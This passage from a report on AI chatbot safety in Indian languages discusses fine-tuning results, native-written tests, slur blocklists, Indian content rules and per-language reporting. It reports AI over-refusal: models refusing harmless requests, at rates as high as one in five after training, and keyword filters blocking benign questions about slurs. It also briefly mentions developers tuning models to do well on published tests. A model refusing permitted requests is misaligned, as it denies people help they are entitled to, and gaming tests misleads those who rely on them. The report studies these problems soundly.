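| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 19.8 | 83.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 84.0 | 68.5 |

Harmful answers fell in all four models, and by a factor of seven or more in three of them. They fell almost as much in languages absent from the training as in the others. Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, fell in both Apertus models, but Olmo went from refusing almost no harmless requests to refusing one in five. Llama's over-refusal rose to 14.1% after the first stage of training and fell back to 5.3% after the second.

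The over-refusal figures are uncertain. Experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. But Llama's refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on a separate English test of over-refusal. The researchers' AI judge rated around a fifth of those requests harmful, so part of that rise may also be justified.

Mathematics scores fell by 7 to 16 points, which would worry a company selling a Hindi tutoring app. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general-purpose examples they mixed into the training caused the drop, and a developer with better data might be able to fix it.

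These averages don't show what happened in Hindi or Odia. Miao and colleagues provide a hint about Bengali. They also tried training only in languages with plenty of data, after which Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 5.9% of requests in one multilingual test but 23.4% in MultiJail, whose lower-resource languages include Bengali. The European results of Krasnodębska and colleagues suggest the same pattern. A developer that wants to protect Odia speakers should therefore probably include some Odia examples, even though training in other languages will also help.

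The platforms offer no close precedent for this remedy, since labelling more posts improves the classifier that filters text but doesn't change whoever writes it. The figures above also all come from benchmark tests of small models. The low rates of harmful answers in Hindi from Anthropic's models suggest that a deployed model can do well, but the company doesn't report how much of its safety training was in Hindi.

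### Tests that native speakers write

Developers must find a weakness before they can train against it, but some of the main Indian tests, including *IndicSafe*, were first written in English. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* used Claude Opus to translate its harmful requests from English, and native speakers checked a small sample.

A Tamil speaker writing requests from scratch would come up with different ones. Some would be in Latin letters with English words mixed in, and some would depend on a caste name or a local rumour that no English sentence would have suggested.

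Neuwinger and colleagues provide some evidence that such details matter. They compared requests that named generic targets with otherwise identical requests that named local ones. The two kinds got harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that failed in either form failed in both. A test without local names would therefore have given roughly the right failure rate while missing many of the individual failures. Variety in general also helps, since the researchers would have missed about half of the templates that could produce a harmful answer if they had filled each one only once.

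Native-written tests make languages harder to compare. If a model fails on 5% of the Hindi requests and 10% of the Tamil ones, the Tamil authors may simply have written harder requests. One solution is to translate the Tamil requests into Hindi and English and run every version. If a model answers a harmful request in Tamil but refuses the English translation, its training in Tamil is probably the problem. If it answers both, it probably doesn't recognise the harm in any language.

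The evidence from platforms is indirect. Activists who helped label hate speech recognised local insults such as "shuttlecock". But a better test protects users only if the developer acts on the results.

### Lists of slurs

Public slur lists such as Tattle's draw on people who have seen or received the abuse, so they can include words that a policy team in California might not think of. A program compares each word of a message with the list. If it finds a match, it hides the word, blocks the message or sends the message to a reviewer.

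A blocklist of insults is cheap and works in languages with far too little data to train a classifier. However, it needs many spellings of each romanised word and regular updates, since users invent new insults when a platform blocks the old ones.

The bigger problem is that a match shows only that the word is present. Suppose 100 requests to a chatbot contain a caste slur. Thirty ask for abusive messages, and the other 70 ask what the word means, for help with a police complaint, or for a translation of a poem by someone who has reclaimed it. A filter that relies on the list blocks all 100, so 70 of its refusals are mistakes, and many of them affect the people the slur targets. *Miya*, a reclaimed insult in Assam, would cause the same problem. The filter also misses every request for abuse that contains no slur.

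A word list is more useful as an input to tests or to a guard model. A developer could use it to write test requests, half of them abusive and half harmless, or to choose which messages a guard model should examine more closely. The developer could also give the guard model a note on what each word means and who uses it. These uses are plausible, but Facebook never published results from the nearest precedent, its effort to show posts with key Assamese hate words to fewer people.

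### What Indian rules require

India's most important recent rules on AI content are the IT ministry's 10 February 2026 amendments to its Information Technology Rules. The rules apply to intermediaries, which are services such as social networks that carry other people's content. According to Business Today (2026), the changes took effect on 20 February and require clear labels and permanent metadata on AI-generated content. They define this content as audio, visual or audio-visual, so a chatbot's written answer appears to need no label. Bar and Bench (2026) reports that the existing duties to remove unlawful content now also cover AI-generated content.

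Labels could help with AI-made images like those used in communal propaganda, but not with real footage that has a false caption, such as the video of dead Syrian children that circulated before the Rainpada killings.

The amendments also shortened the deadline for government removal requests from 36 hours to three. A company with few reviewers who read Assamese may not be able to judge an Assamese post in three hours, and its safest choice is then to remove the post unreviewed. A short deadline could therefore cause the most wrongful removals in the languages that companies already neglect.

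None of these duties to label or remove content requires a developer to test a chatbot in an Indian language. Public bodies have begun some testing themselves, including the IT ministry's small trial of Inspect India Evals. In August, AI4Bharat, based at the public university IIT Madras, and the company Josh Talks AI launched a platform for testing AI in Indian languages, accents and dialects. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) reports that it will cover safety, cultural appropriateness and voice. Most safety benchmarks leave out voice.

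The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (October 2026) called for a dedicated public body. An Indian institute could presumably have found more Telugu annotators for the joint testing exercise, which had only one.

### Government pressure and political speech

Government pressure can change a deployed AI product, as it may have done when X restricted Grok's photo editing in January 2026. Rules can also make a company spend money quickly. Since February, large platforms have had to search automatically for exact copies of content they removed on government orders. Meta called its work on this system "unprecedented". A rule requiring tests in all 22 scheduled languages might similarly make developers pay for unprofitable work in Odia or Santali.

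But Meta's spending went on matching copies of removed content, which requires no knowledge of any Indian language. *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) explains that a single removal order now starts an automated search for copies. Critics say the system has already blocked lawful political posts. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months, according to the opinion article *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026).

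The increase doesn't prove that Meta removed lawful posts, because the total would have risen by roughly this much if the number of orders had stayed the same and Meta had correctly removed about 130 copies of each item. Individual cases are better evidence. In November, the youth wing of the opposition Congress party sued Meta and the government over blocked posts that included birthday greetings and wedding invitations. It said that their only common feature was the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi. Meta says its system looks for identical copies and that the company is still refining it. The system may have matched a photograph from a removed post without checking the new text around it, much as a slur filter matches a word without checking the rest of the sentence.

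The Congress party chose which posts to put before the court, so we can't tell from them how common such errors are. Others have complained too. Sinha mentions a political cartoonist whose account Instagram restricted, and the legal news site LiveLaw, which has brought its own case. Meta opposed the Congress petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until January.

Companies also face pressure to keep some content up. In August a parliamentary committee warned that Meta could lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts unless Mark Zuckerberg apologised for the brief removal of a video by Prime Minister Modi, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). A company has a strong incentive to favour the ruling party if it risks losing this protection both for keeping posts the government wants removed and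 for removing the prime minister's posts.

The same incentive could affect chatbots. For platforms, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports a December advisory that asks them to show affected users the government's notice, although the advisory excludes one important class of blocking orders. Chatbot refusals come with no such notice of government pressure, so any rule that requires safety tests in Indian languages should also require tests of over-refusal, with matching questions about government and opposition politicians.

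### Publishing results for each language

Another proposal is that developers publish their safety results for every language they serve. English results alone can overstate or understate how safe a model is in other languages. In one test by Neuwinger and colleagues, the open model Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to none of the original English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to 13.0% of the English requests and 5.3% of the translated ones. A company in Chennai choosing between them on the English figures would pick Olmo, although Llama was safer on average in the other languages.

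The platforms' experience supports requiring companies to publish measurements, but it also shows that publication is useful only if companies have to publish the right ones. Facebook's worldwide averages hid the results for individual languages, and Meta's monthly reports for India left out the prevalence of violating content.

A chatbot's developer should report, at minimum, the rates of harmful answers and over-refusal in each language, with the number of requests behind each figure. The number matters because a model that gives no harmful answers to 100 requests in Assamese could still have a true rate as high as about 3%. The developer should also report whether native speakers wrote or checked the requests, whether any were in Latin letters, and whether the test included the extra safeguards on its own website.

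Publishing the results would help people with bad intentions choose which language to use. But anyone with a translation program can already try a request in ten languages within minutes, while a school or hospital buying a chatbot has no comparable way to measure its safety. A developer could also fix a serious weakness before publishing it. Another risk is that companies would train their models to do well on the published tests. Keeping some requests secret and replacing them regularly would reduce this risk.

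A large developer could run the tests cheaply. A thousand requests in each of India's 22 scheduled languages would produce 22,000 answers, about a third as many as IndicSafe collected. Finding people to check the answers in Dogri or Santali would be harder, and small companies might need a public body to do it for them.

Anthropic's cards of February and April 2026 show that publishing results for each language is practical for a deployed model. Its September card gave only averages, so buyers can't rely on a voluntary practice to continue. No one has tested whether publishing these results would lead developers to improve their models in the languages where they perform worst.
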